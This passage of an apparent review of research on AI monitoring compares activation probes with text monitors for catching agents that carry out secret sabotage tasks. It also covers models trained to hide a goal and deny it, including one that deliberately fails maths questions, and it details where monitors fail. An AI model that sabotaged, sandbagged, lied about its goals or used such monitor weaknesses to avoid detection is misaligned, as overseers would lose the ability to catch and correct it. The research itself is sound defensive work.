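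Setting a strict threshold takes many honest runs. If a threshold would flag a share α of honest runs, the chance that m independent honest runs all fall below it is (1 − α)^m. To be 95% confident that this share is at most 5%, an operator needs at least 59 honest runs, all below the threshold. For 1%, the minimum is 299, slightly more than the 295 in AgentDecept's test. Ordinary chat is plentiful, but it is a poor guide to how honest agents score. *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* reports that the 2025 deception probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies with a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat.

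### Larger probes and more training data

*Telling FIBS* (2026) probes the agent's own activations and tests whether larger probes and much more data help. Its training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples, and half of the transcripts end in a falsehood.

About three quarters of the transcripts take an existing example and add a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a reply of "Yes" or "No". Both the first answer and the reply may be true or false. "Yes" is honest only if the first answer was true, so a probe can't succeed by recognising the word or by checking only the first answer. The other transcripts include deception games, replies under pressure to lie, and false accounts of what a tool returned. Other models wrote nearly all of them, and only 5.5% contain any written reasoning.

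The researchers trained four kinds of probe on activations from six layers, spread between 30% and 90% of the way through the network. Two, a linear probe and a small neural network, score one token at a time and average the scores over the layers. The other two combine information from every token in the final question and reply.

The early-fusion covariance (EFC) probe joins each token's activations from the six layers and compresses them to 64 numbers. It then computes the average of those numbers over the tokens, and their covariance. Suppose two tokens have the values (1, 1) and (0, 0) in one text, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) in another. The averages are the same, but the covariance between the two numbers is +0.25 in the first text and −0.25 in the second. The probe takes a smoothed square root S of the covariance matrix and computes 256 features from it:

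z(k) = a(k)ᵀ S b(k), where the probe learns the vectors a(k) and b(k)

A linear classifier combines these features with the 64 averages. Like a plain average, the result ignores the order of the tokens.

The axial probe is a small transformer that does use order. It alternates between attention across tokens and attention across layers. For 100 tokens and six layers, this takes about 64,000 comparisons per block, while comparing every token-layer pair with every other would take 360,000. On the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the axial probe has 7.3 million parameters, the EFC probe has 3.2 million, and the six linear probes together have about 25,000.

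The amount of training data mattered more than its variety. Increasing the training set from 39,000 examples to about 153,000 raised the average AUROC on sabotage for every probe on the three largest models, though usually by 0.01 or less. With 39,000 examples, using 28 families instead of 14 changed the average by at most 0.005.

### Sabotage, and monitors that read only the text

In the sabotage tests, agents received an ordinary task and, in some runs, a system prompt with a secret second task. SHADE-Arena covers office-style work and BashArena covers system administration. A language model marked the first step that served the secret task. That step and all later ones count as positive, while earlier steps and all steps of honest runs count as negative.

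After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and inserted both possible answers. The step's score is the probe's score for "No" minus its score for "Yes". The probe still serves as a lie detector, but the denial it scores comes from the researchers rather than the agent.

The text monitors read the user's request and the agent's actions, but not its reasoning or its system prompt, and gave each step a suspicion score from 0 to 100. In this table for BashArena, each cell gives the AUROC and the share of positive steps caught at a 1% false-alarm rate per step:

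| Agent | Claude Haiku 5.5 as monitor | The agent's own model as monitor | EFC probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.976, 35% | 0.957, 42% | 0.980, 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.967, 51% | 0.866, 0% | 0.972, 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.967, 48% | 0.978, 76% | 0.991, 92% |

On Qwen's runs, the probe and Haiku have almost the same AUROC, but the probe catches twice as many steps. Part of the gap arises because text monitors give coarse scores. Nemotron gave the top score of 100 to 1.03% of the negative steps in its own runs, so no threshold could keep false alarms to 1%, and its catch rate is zero. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in the same way on all three agents, partly because its provider blocked some requests and the researchers counted each block as an alarm.

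The probe's small lead over Haiku in AUROC also depends on the question. The BashArena question was more specific, about "a hidden side task". With the general question, every probe's AUROC on Qwen's runs was 0.03 to 0.06 lower, which would put this probe behind Haiku.

On SHADE-Arena, the best probe on Qwen had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor. The EFC probe caught 73% of positive steps at the 1% threshold, at least 25 percentage points more than Kimi K3 did as a text monitor. Text monitors sometimes caught more than the probes, although the paper concludes that probes outperformed every text monitor. On Kimi K3's runs, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% and the EFC probe caught 64.5%. On Nemotron's runs at a 5% threshold, Haiku caught 88.9% and the best probe caught 78.9%. The best probe on Nemotron's runs was the linear one, so larger probes don't always do better.

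The comparison is also uneven because the probed model has read the system prompt that describes the secret task. In real sabotage, the goal might come from training and not appear in the prompt. However, the probe must be detecting more than the prompt. If it only distinguished runs with a secret task from honest runs, it would score the steps before the sabotage the same as those after it, and its AUROC on Qwen's SHADE-Arena runs would be about 0.83, well below the actual 0.987.

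The researchers set each threshold on the same negative steps they used to measure false alarms, so the false alarm rate may be higher on new tasks. False alarms also accumulate over long runs. Qwen's honest BashArena runs averaged 78 steps, and if false alarms occurred independently at 1% per step, 54% of these runs would trigger at least one. But catching 73% of the steps after sabotage begins could mean catching nearly every sabotaged run, since the monitor needs to flag only one step in each.

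The clearest advantage of probes is how little computation they use. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models at a different monitoring task, while using about a million times less computation. The probes in *Telling FIBS* use somewhat more, because the agent's model has to process the added question after every step.

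### Denying a hidden goal

Text alone can't reveal a lie if an honest model would give the same reply. *Telling FIBS* tests a probe on such lies, using eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B that researchers trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, including seven from Cooney and colleagues. The probe has to separate a model's false denials of its own goal from its true denials of goals it doesn't have.

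The axial probe's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.997, with a median of 0.91. At a 2% false-alarm rate, it caught between 5% and 94% of the lies, with a median of 40%. A much simpler method, asking the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.91 and 39% of the lies caught. Neither method was consistently better. For a model that secretly assumes the user is a woman, comparing the probabilities caught 74% of the lies and the probe caught 48%. For one that flatters certain researchers, the figures were 7% and 42%.

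The best evidence that the probe responds to more than wording comes from a model that promotes a fictional company, but only to enterprise customers. The system prompts for enterprise customers and free users differ by one line. The probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers, which were lies, but only 2% of its denials to free users, with whom the model behaved as if it had no such goal.

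The 5% came from a model that deliberately gets maths questions wrong in English. Adding an example of this behaviour to the transcript raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.93. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't represent itself as having the goal until something brings it up. But the example also puts evidence of the goal into the text, which makes the lie more like those in the training data.

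### Learning from a handful of examples

FIBS contains tens of thousands of falsehoods, most of them staged. A developer who wants to detect a new kind of misbehaviour may have only two or three real examples of it, but many examples of normal behaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether the normal examples can make up for the shortage.

Probes on Gemma-2-9B were trained to recognise spam emails, and probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise dishonest answers in the MASK benchmark. For each task, one set of probes was trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and another on the same few positives with more negatives (1,750 for spam, 340 for dishonesty). Training for the linear probes gave each class equal total weight, so with 10 spam emails and 1,750 normal ones, each spam email counted 175 times as much as a normal one. The extra negatives plausibly help because they cover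 more of the variation in normal activations.

The table shows how much the extra negatives improved the five best types of probe on average. Catch rates are measured at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Test | 1 to 10 positives: AUROC, catch rate | 50 to 150 positives: AUROC, catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045, +9.3 points | 0.000, +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055, +3.4 points | +0.007, +4.1 points |
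| Spam text messages, after training on emails | +0.012, −3.1 points | −0.011, −5.9 points |

These are gains in catch rate over balanced training, so they don't show that a probe trained on three examples is reliable. The gains mostly disappear on text messages, even though spam is much the same concept there. Doubling the number of spam examples with GPT-4o mini raised the catch rate by another 10.4 points on average, but generating 10 or 20 times as many lowered performance, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the synthetic emails.

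The experiments support calling such probes "reliable", as the title does, only under favourable conditions. The concept was familiar, the test examples came from the same source as the training examples, and the researchers kept only cases where the model knew the right answer. A new form of sabotage might meet none of these conditions, and neither of the tasks tested involved an agent.

They also probed only one layer in each model, and for spam they used the layer that earlier work had found best. Someone with three examples of a new problem has no earlier work to rely on, and needs all three to train the probe, which leaves none for comparing layers. *Testing few shot coup probes*, which considers how to catch a model's first few escape attempts, found that performance varied significantly with the layer and with the method of averaging over tokens.
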